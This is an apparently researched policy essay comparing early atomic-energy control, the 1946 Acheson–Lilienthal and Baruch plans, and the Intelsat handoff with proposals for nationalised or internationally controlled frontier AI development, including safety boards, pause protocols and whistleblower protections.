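The commission discovered how bad this was after it took over. On 3 April 1947 its members told President Truman that the supply of bombs was very small and that none was assembled. The number was so secret that they left it blank in the report and told him in person. Historians have since estimated it at about seven. The civilian assembly teams no longer existed, and the Army had not finished training replacements. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, calls Los Alamos at that time "but a shell of the wartime organization". At Hanford, in Washington state, the Army had shut down one of the three reactors that made plutonium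 and was running the others at reduced power to make them last.

The record on safety is mixed. Two Los Alamos scientists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, received fatal doses of radiation while handling nuclear material, in August 1945 and May 1946. Inexperience was not the cause, since the first accident happened before most people left and Slotin was a senior expert. But the laboratory abolished the post of safety engineer in January 1946, when the Army centralised accident prevention. Some divisions' safety committees then lost interest, and the laboratory restored the post in December. From 1945 to 1946, working days lost to injury rose from 2.5 to 8.2 per thousand hours worked, although a single death can account for much of such a rise.

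A dispute in March 1947 showed how a written safety rule can lose its force when control changes hands. The Atomic Energy Commission had taken over the Army's atomic programme, and scientists at the Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were experimenting with enough uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction. After Slotin's death, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Army's programme, had ordered laboratories to submit a written plan for approval before any such experiment. Eugene Wigner, who helped to direct Clinton, believed that a recent meeting of laboratory directors had replaced the order. When an officer warned him that it still applied, Wigner replied that he took his orders from Monsanto, the chemical company that ran the laboratory under contract. The commission's head of production halted the experiment, and Wigner got approval two weeks later. The commission had tried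 to prevent such confusion by telling all the staff it inherited to carry on as they had under the Army, according to its report to Congress (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947).

### Laboratories that the state owns and others run

The law allowed the commission to run every site with its own employees, but the commission chose to keep the Army's wartime arrangement, in which the government owned the laboratories and factories while companies and universities ran them and employed the staff. By Hewlett and Duncan's count, it inherited about 6,000 government workers, a third of them military, and 38,000 contractor employees. The commission's report gives more than 5,000 government workers and more than 50,000 contractor employees. On either count, contractors employed about nine in ten of the workers.

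In November 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that the laboratory would not keep or attract capable people under continued Army operation, and he proposed a single civilian contractor. The commission extended the University of California's contract to run the laboratory, promised better living conditions and made reviving weapons research its first priority. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, had already helped create two laboratories for general research, partly to keep scientists who did not want to spend their careers on weapons. The University of Chicago ran one, Argonne, and nine universities together founded the other, Brookhaven. Contractors now run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories.

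Better pay, housing and a clear mission probably did more than the contracts to save Los Alamos, since the University of California had been the contractor the whole time people were leaving. Clinton's scientists were also demoralised under a contractor, because they resented Monsanto's attempts to make them company men. Contracting let the state change who was in charge at the top without making tens of thousands of people change employers. An AI version could leave safety researchers on a company's or university's payroll while the government took the weights and the authority over release. It would need to settle in advance whose order to stop counts, a question Wigner raised.

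### Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse considers the most extreme takeover, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this would be wise. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features that would make the project less dangerous:

- **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list. Urgent warnings go through a separate channel, and staff can dissent formally.
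- **Pause protocols.** The project defines in advance the risks that will make it halt, and both junior staff and the president can order a stop.
- **Board oversight.** Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid the riskiest steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the safety work is effective, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
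- **A geopolitics division.** Its staff follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model's weights.
- **A verification project.** Researchers, perhaps at a national laboratory, develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **An automated research plan.** The board sets limits on how far the project may use AI to speed up its own research.

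The board, the dissent channel and the pause procedure are the features most likely to conflict with a customer's urgent request. Suppose the project has just trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Testing whether it stays within its instructions when it works alone will take six more weeks. A crisis begins abroad, and a military command asks for the model within ten days.

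Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical team to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, before the project deploys a model internally or gives it new permissions. The team could not complete the case until it had finished the tests. The board would then have to approve by a supermajority. If the board had five members, like the two nuclear safety bodies she takes as models, and needed four votes to approve, any two members could block approval.

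The command could argue that the board has no say. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, though she admits that the two can't be clearly separated. She writes that the board should be able to halt deployment, but the approvals she lists concern training and research inside the project. Congress would have to say explicitly that no model goes to any outside user, including the armed forces, unless the board votes to approve it. Her scheme also lets the board approve some uses and not others, so the board could approve less than the command wanted. For example, it might allow the model to look for flaws in American systems on an isolated network while the remaining tests continued.

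A president who disliked the board's refusal might replace its members. The closest model for a board with binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a cause. Even a formally independent board can give in to pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days.

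An engineer might believe that the leadership has falsely told the board that the tests are nearly complete. For such cases, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like the regulator's own, in which three people outside the engineer's chain of command review the complaint and must resolve it. A representative can speak for the engineer to protect their identity, although in a small team the technical details might reveal it. The main weakness is delay, because a panel that took a month would report after the model had been handed over. The engineer would therefore need the emergency channel, which Hastings-Woodhouse models on a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

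The engineer's legal protection is also doubtful. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but the tests that would show whether such a danger exists are unfinished. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

The pause procedure helps least in this case because the model has already finished training. The procedure lets any technical worker stop a training run through one designated colleague. Longer pauses need more senior approval, and the board makes the final decision. Once the command has a copy of the model on its own network, the project cannot switch it off, just as Anthropic could not switch off the version of Claude it had supplied to the Pentagon. The power to pause would have to cover delivery of the model, and someone on the safety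 team would have to hold that power.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers may be unable to produce convincing safety cases for much more capable models before it becomes possible to train them, so she expects long pauses. A military customer might accept a six-week delay but would probably try to get round a board that could not say when, if ever, it would give approval.

### Government AI institutes

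The American government has few people of its own to staff such a project. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the center in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in June 2025.

The leaders of CAISI, the US government's AI safety centre, have not stayed long. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April 2026. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that officials forced him out because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).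 Arvind Raman, who runs the parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, is much stronger. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Ordinary American federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 that year. Experienced researchers at the leading companies can earn several times either figure. The problem dates back to at least 1947, when senators objected to the Atomic Energy Commission paying its chief lawyer $14,000, $4,000 more than an assistant attorney general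 earned.

Security clearances would shrink the pool further. British recruits must pass government vetting before they start, and Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. A project that admitted only cleared American citizens would immediately lose many of the developers' foreign researchers.

Neither institute could take over a leading developer's safety work on its own, and the American one, CAISI, would struggle even to supervise it. Hastings-Woodhouse names CAISI as an obvious source of board members, along with independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models. CAISI is less promising now than when she wrote in September 2025. If a past job at a leading company now disqualifies people from government posts, the administration has also ruled out many of the people who know the models best.

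### Security, secrecy and deadlines

A takeover could reduce the pressure to rush, as well as protect models from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could apply one set of conditions for pausing. This is hard for competing companies. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival pulled ahead.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leaves open whether merging the American developers into one project would improve security. A single project would have more resources to defend itself, but governments could also help several companies defend themselves, and a single project might provoke larger attacks sooner. The race with China would probably be the reason for a merger, but a merger would not end it.

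Governments also set deadlines for political and military reasons. The original date for the 1946 Bikini nuclear tests left Los Alamos no time to design equipment for them, so its staff adapted radio gear that caused problems all summer. The tests took up about an eighth of the laboratory for nearly nine months and almost stopped work in the division that engineered the weapons. That November the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the laboratory had done too little research on the special hazards of its work.

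Secrecy makes such neglect harder to notice. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put strict secrecy into law, and in 1947 the commission's scientific advisers complained that security rules were hampering the exchange of information between its laboratories. Scientists inside the wartime project had little influence over how the government used their work. The committee that advised on using the bomb against Japan consulted a panel of four physicists, but their advice was not binding, and many of their colleagues disagreed in a report and a petition.

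Employees of a private AI company who think it is acting recklessly can resign and describe what they saw, though they risk a lawsuit. On a classified project, they could go to prison for the same disclosure. Congress could adopt the "reasonable belief" standard before any takeover, but that would protect staff only when they spoke to people cleared to receive the information.

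## The 1946 plan to place atomic energy under an international authority

In 1946, while Congress was deciding which American agency would own the atomic bomb programme, the State Department was planning how to hand most of it to the United Nations. The Soviet Union was to take part from the start, so the plan would have skipped the stage in which a leading country shares control only with its allies. President Truman's government presented a version of the plan that June, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. By the time the talks stopped in 1949, both countries had tested a bomb.

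In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. With Soviet agreement, the United Nations set up a 12-member commission in January 1946 to propose controls. This UN Atomic Energy Commission only negotiated and had no connection with the American agency of the same name that took over Los Alamos a year later.

To prepare the American position, the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee recruited five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and three industrial executives. They worked for seven weeks and reported in March. Oppenheimer wrote much of their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*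 (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report describes itself as a foundation to build on and leaves many details to negotiators.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants concluded unanimously that a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to enforce it, could not provide security while countries ran their own atomic industries. They had started with that idea, as had most people who looked for a solution in 1945.

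A reactor that produces power from uranium also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so honest and dishonest countries would own the same equipment. Inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the output. They would also have to watch every stage from the mine to the bomb, because the consultants found no single point at which outside checks were reliable enough.

Inspection would take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that separates bomb-grade uranium. The inspectors would have to read meters, question staff of every rank, track where scientists worked, and see industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would probably resent this as much as anyone.

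The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also doubted that good scientists would take work as dreary as inspection. An agency that only policed would soon know less than the people it policed, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Every inspection would also call a country's good faith into question publicly, and a country that suspected its neighbours would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

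### What the authority would own

The consultants proposed transferring the dangerous work from individual nations to a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines. It would own the refineries, the stockpiles, the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that enriched uranium, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also do all research on atomic explosives.

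If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, a country that opened a mine would be breaking the agreement whatever it planned to do with the ore, so nobody would need to judge its intentions. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They started with uranium because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, it had little commercial use, and they believed rich deposits existed in few places. They added thorium because a country with some uranium could turn thorium into bomb material.

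Countries and companies could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research with radioactive materials. They could also run small reactors and, in time, power stations on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it would work in a reactor but not easily in a bomb. The consultants conceded that a skilled country could reverse the process, but estimated that it would need two or three years to make a few bombs from one power station's fuel.

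Neither of the plan's technical assumptions lasted. Other scientists criticized the plan's reliance on denaturing as soon as the report was public, and the technique never became a dependable safeguard. *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos (Summerscales, 2026), reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found much more uranium than anyone expected, which made control of the mines unworkable. Within a decade, an Authority founded in 1947 would have had to rely on its control of the plants.

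The Authority's ownership of a plant would not stop the host government from sending in soldiers. The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on the Authority building similar plants and keeping similar stockpiles in several countries. If a government seized those on its territory, it would reveal its intentions, and other governments could take over the plants and stockpiles on theirs, so the seizure would not give it a decisive lead.

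Spreading the plants among countries would have protected those that had them better than those that did not, which would have had to rely on others to respond. It would also have given more countries the means of making bombs, so a collapse could have left several of them close to having one. But the existing distribution was hardly stable either. As the consultants admitted, the big American plants left other countries to trust in America's peaceful purposes or build secret programmes of their own.

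### The transition, step by step

The United States would reveal its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee, which included General Groves, the head of the wartime programme, described four of them in its covering letter:

1. During the UN negotiations, the United States would give the other delegations enough theory to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had set up the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science.
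3. When the Authority was ready to run plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
4. When the Authority took over research on explosives, at the end, it would learn how to build the bomb.

The committee thought the first stage could save up to a year for a rival that already had the industry, scientists and uranium to build a bomb within five years. The consultants considered this a small sacrifice. Seven leading scientists from the wartime programme had recently advised the Army on which secrets to release. Everything needed for the first stage was either already public or on their list for release, which they had drawn up assuming there would be no international control.

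The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take physical control of them, because the consultants believed that nothing else could work until it had done so. It would then take over production plants, and after them explosives. In the meantime, the United States would keep its bombs, its plants and Los Alamos. It would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the plan set no date.

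The consultants left the rest of the timetable to diplomats. They argued that the order of the steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked afterwards. That was true, but it meant that they had designed the final system in detail without settling the most disputed part of the transition to it.

The consultants explained that if the plan collapsed midway, the United States would still be in a "favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because some plants would be on American soil throughout the transition. Its advantage would come increasingly from what it physically held and less from other countries' ignorance. A dishonest member could use the early disclosures to speed up its own programme, but the consultants expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway. They wrote this to reassure Americans, but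 to a Soviet reader it meant that the United States would be ahead at whatever point the deal failed.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's proposal. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its control of dangerous plants and the gradual transition, but added punishments for violations. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work.

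Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such punishment. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for debate. He also stated explicitly, where the consultants had been vague, that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was operating and the punishments were in place.

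Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch also moved mining and refining to private industry, but his speech is less definite. He wanted uranium under the Authority's "dominion", with the form of control varying by deposit and as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements.

The demand about the veto caused the most argument, though it would probably have achieved the least. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, all saw that it would achieve little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, by war if necessary, regardless of any vote in the Security Council. But the demand threatened the Soviet Union's main legal protection in an organisation where America's friends had a majority.

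Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy all their weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that members kept the agreement, with the veto still applying in the Council. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

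The Soviet position softened on paper that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose checks of any kind. In November Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. These bodies would still have inspected national industries, an approach the American consultants had rejected in March.

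At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Wu (1972) writes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947 and that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

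### Why it failed

The order of the steps made each plan unacceptable to the other side. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to a uranium survey while America went on making bombs. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both immediately. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the survey having given up very little. The order of steps in Gromyko's plan exposed the Americans in the same way. Neither side could trust the other to continue once it had got what it wanted, which made this a commitment problem.

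Inspection posed a similar problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where the Soviet atomic sites were. American planners knew of few such targets, and several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have satisfied one government without seeming to threaten the other's survival.

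A better timetable would have helped only if Stalin had been willing to do without a bomb, and the evidence suggests he was not. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, before any negotiation began. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, so even this explanation partly depends on American behaviour. Historians also know much less about decisions in Moscow than in Washington, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their study.

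The American consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but their superiors were less committed to it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. Baruch preferred no deal to making a substantial concession because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. The Americans also went ahead with the Bikini tests that summer, while the UN commission was discussing how to abolish the bomb. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer's later judgement that the Baruch Plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

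Secrecy helps to explain that confidence. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed four. His estimate rested partly on a secret Allied effort to buy up the world's uranium, which the United States was proposing to place under the UN. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime research, expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but security rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Because the Soviet Union had spies inside the American programme, secrecy did less to keep it ignorant than to convince American leaders that they could safely fail to reach an agreement.

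Either Stalin's determination or the order of the steps could have defeated the plan on its own. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined and doubt that better policymaking would have prevented it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on the two sides. American half-heartedness probably did not change the result, but it explains why Baruch's team made so little effort to find a compromise.

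### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for people who may negotiate over technologies such as AI. The most hopeful is that a proposal which would normally seem naive can become official policy if the technology is frightening enough and politics is already in upheaval. The coalition behind such a proposal will include idealists and cynics. Officials who care mainly about national power may be essential to it, but their support can disappear quickly, as Truman's did.

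Another lesson is that secrecy gives power to whoever controls the secrets, as it did to Groves. Public opinion is also very influential and often confused. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Technical experts can shape policy if they understand politics, which many atomic scientists did not. The remaining lessons are that governments muddle through, that it is hard to agree on a workable scheme, and that even trying to cooperate is risky.

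This is a single case, and a few accidents could have changed its course. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn more from how people made their decisions than from the outcome. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, which may be their most practical advice. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for international control just before he retired, when he had little to lose.

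### Uranium, chips and weights

The consultants built their plan on a material that was physical, apparently scarce and necessary for every bomb. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, because they are also physical and every frontier project needs many of them. A few companies make the most advanced ones, so an international authority could track them from the factory, much as the Authority would have tracked uranium from the mine. The "red light" rule might also apply to AI. If only an international body could lawfully run computing clusters above a certain size, anyone else's cluster of that size would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

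Uranium was much easier to take over, however. It had few other uses in 1946, and the American state already owned the atomic plants. Private companies own most AI chips and use them to serve ordinary customers. Zaidi and Dafoe note both differences and add that the AI field costs less to enter and that no disaster like Hiroshima has made AI's dangers plain. If an authority allowed private companies large clusters for running models, it would have to check that they were not training new ones. It would then have to judge the purpose of the work, which the consultants had tried to avoid.

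Better algorithms would shift the line between safe and dangerous clusters. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous atomic activities to move too, which is one reason they wanted the Authority to do research. Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI, because an international inspectorate that built no models would depend on the companies to tell it what had become dangerous.

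Model weights are a worse fit for the 1946 plan because, unlike ore, they can be copied. They are also closer to a finished product than the theory of the bomb was. In 1946 a country that learned all the theory still faced years of industrial work, so the United States could disclose it early at modest risk. A country that obtained a frontier model's weights would need only the chips to run it.

This undermines the idea of protecting the system by spreading it among countries. Other countries would have seen the seizure of a reactor and, by Baruch's estimate, would have had up to a year to respond. Copying weights might leave no trace, and storing them in several countries would give thieves more places to try. Data centres suit the scheme better, because soldiers entering one would be as visible as soldiers entering a reactor. But a government that seized a data centre where a model was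 already running might be able to use that model within days.

The consultants' reassurance about a breakdown would also hold only in part for AI. If an agreement collapsed midway, the leading country would still have the chips on its own territory, but it could not take back any weights or know-how it had already shared.

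## Intelsat, a satellite system that passed from American to international management

Fifteen years after the talks on atomic energy stopped, the United States began a successful handoff of control over communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television between continents. The recipient was the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company managed its satellites and cast most of the votes. By 1979 Intelsat had its own international management, and the United States could no longer block a decision alone. The Soviet Union did not join, so the handoff did not depend on resolving the mutual distrust that had divided the two countries in 1946.

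### A company created to share

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit. Six weeks later President Kennedy announced that the United States would land on the moon and build a global system of communications satellites. His officials then argued about who should own the system. According to Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill in Forethought's paper on Intelsat, the Defense Department wanted private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments.

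In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress combined private ownership with government supervision. The act authorised a profit-making private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build the system together with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half the shares and elect six of the 15 directors. Other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. No telephone company could vote for more than three directors, which limited the influence of AT&T, the firm that handled almost all international calls from the United States. The president also had to supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments.

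Several senators had held up the bill with a long filibuster. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation in talks over Intelsat, recalled their argument in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). They thought the United States should own the satellites and lease circuits to everyone else because it had developed the technology. They lost, and the country was committed to sharing before its officials had worked out any terms.

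### The interim agreement

*Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a US State Department volume of official records, includes a briefing for talks with the Europeans in February 1964. In it, American officials suggested that their bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. They expected European governments to worry most that this monopoly would become permanent. They thought the United States might have to make promises about the eventual organisation in return for COMSAT running the system at first.

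COMSAT wanted to negotiate with countries one at a time, but the Europeans insisted on bargaining as a bloc. The United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The interim agreement opened for signature and came into force on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress passed the Act.

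Members paid for the satellites and owned them jointly, in proportion to quotas based on their expected telephone traffic. A committee of the larger contributors governed the system. COMSAT, the largest owner, managed it under the committee's direction and also cast the American votes. For the system's satellites, members could use inventions made under the shared contracts without paying royalties.

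The agreement left the permanent terms for later. The committee had to report on them by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Any permanent arrangement had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. The members aimed to have it in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement would continue until permanent terms replaced it. The United States had promised to negotiate but not to reach an agreement, and a deadlock would have left COMSAT in charge.

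### How the votes worked

Each member of the committee had as many votes as its quota. The British government's edition of the treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), lists the starting quotas. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Fifteen other countries shared the remaining 18.4 per cent.

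Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. If newcomers took the full 17 per cent, each founder would keep 83 per cent of its original quota, and the American share would fall from 61 to 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a floor of 50.5 per cent, but 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9. The paper seems to have transposed the last two digits of 61.0. A share of 49.9 per cent would have cost the United States its guaranteed majority.

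That majority let the United States decide ordinary business alone, as long as enough other members attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's own fee, needed wider support. The supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5, so at the start the United States needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them, so at least four more had to come from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could each have supplied those four. The other members had 39 votes in total and needed 73.5, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States.

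After 60 days without agreement, the number of extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for four kinds of decision: the type of satellite for the global system, and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build the early system. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 votes, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them. It could block the other ten kinds of decision indefinitely, including those on charges and COMSAT's fee. Hadshar and MacAskill report that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, though members presumably negotiated with these rules in mind.

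Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. It achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### The permanent agreement

The United States opened the conference on Intelsat's permanent terms in February 1969. Its opening position was to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present", according to the American briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. The first head of the American delegation expected to finish in one meeting, but the talks took 27 months, Washburn told Seavey. Intelsat grew from 69 member countries to 79 in that time, and most members wanted an international organisation rather than one that the United States dominated.

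COMSAT had the most to lose. Washburn thought its chairman, James McCormick, took the outcome as a personal defeat, while other managers accepted that the organisation had to change. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970 that settled many of the disputes. Delegates agreed the final text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973, three years later than planned.

INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971) ended the American veto. It replaced the committee with a Board of Governors, whose votes depended on how much each member used the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive proposal needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of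 the votes.

With 40 per cent of the vote, the United States could block the first route alone, because the other members together had only 60 per cent. It could block the second only if at least three other governors also withheld their support. It could also no longer pass ordinary business by itself. Washburn said COMSAT had accepted a smaller vote partly because it expected other countries' traffic to grow faster than America's, which would have reduced its share anyway.

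Poorer countries gained some influence too. Five or more small members from one region could together send a governor to the board, whatever their combined share, but only five such groups could have seats. Every country had one vote in an Assembly, though it dealt mostly with general policy.

COMSAT gave up management gradually, on a timetable in the agreement's text as the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) reproduces it:

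- **From 1973,** COMSAT ran the satellites under a six-year contract, while a new secretary general handled the administrative work outside that contract.
- **By the end of 1976,** a director general had to take office and begin supervising COMSAT.
- **By February 1978,** the Assembly had to approve the structure of the permanent management.
- **In February 1979,** COMSAT's contract ended and the director general's organisation took over.

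The new management therefore had at least two years to learn from the old one, and everybody knew the final date six years ahead. At Los Alamos, by contrast, most of the staff had left before anyone knew who would own the laboratory. The agreement also told the director general to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so COMSAT could keep working for Intelsat after it stopped managing the system. Some COMSAT staff moved to Intelsat, including Richard Colino, who had represented COMSAT on the American delegation and was Intelsat's director general by 1985. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until its privatisation in 2001.

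### Why the United States shared control

Hadshar and MacAskill trace the decision mainly to the contest with the Soviet Union. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, so a global system offered an early victory. It could also win influence in developing countries, which might otherwise have turned to the Soviet Union or remained dependent on their former colonial rulers. Imposing the system on those countries would have undermined that influence.

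Another reason was fear of a private monopoly. In 1960 AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global system of its own. Its satellites would have flown at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so it would have needed many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, which gave AT&T little reason to serve poorer countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which Intelsat adopted. These stay above one point on the equator and can work with simpler stations.

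Hadshar and MacAskill add that the armed forces also wanted geostationary satellites, but the official records make this doubtful for 1964. That May, Chet Holifield, who chaired a House subcommittee on military operations, wrote to President Johnson about the Defense Department's plans for a medium-altitude system and warned that a geostationary commercial system would not meet the military's specifications.

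The United States also needed other countries' cooperation. A satellite could serve a country only through a ground station there, which that country's government had to build or permit. An international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies. The United States had the money and rockets to launch a system alone, and European governments had no realistic alternative to an American system. But the United States could not have made foreign governments connect to its satellites, so it had less control to give up than its technical lead suggests.

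The United States also made the deal at a good time. The early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, mattered most to American aims, and the interim agreement gave the United States most of the influence over them. In return, it accepted that it would probably have less influence later, which was sensible for a country that expected its lead to shrink.

### The Soviet Union and Intersputnik

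The United States first proposed talks with the Soviet Union in February 1963, and Moscow accepted a year later. The United States was by then settling the satellite system's main terms with other countries, and Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended delaying the Soviet talks until June 1964. By that time, he wrote in a memorandum quoted by the US State Department, talks with the Europeans should have advanced far enough for "the risks of Soviet participation" to be minimal.

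When the two sides met in Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected that the American majority was based on telephone traffic, with little weight given to television. They also feared that the committee could impose harsh terms on countries that joined late. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

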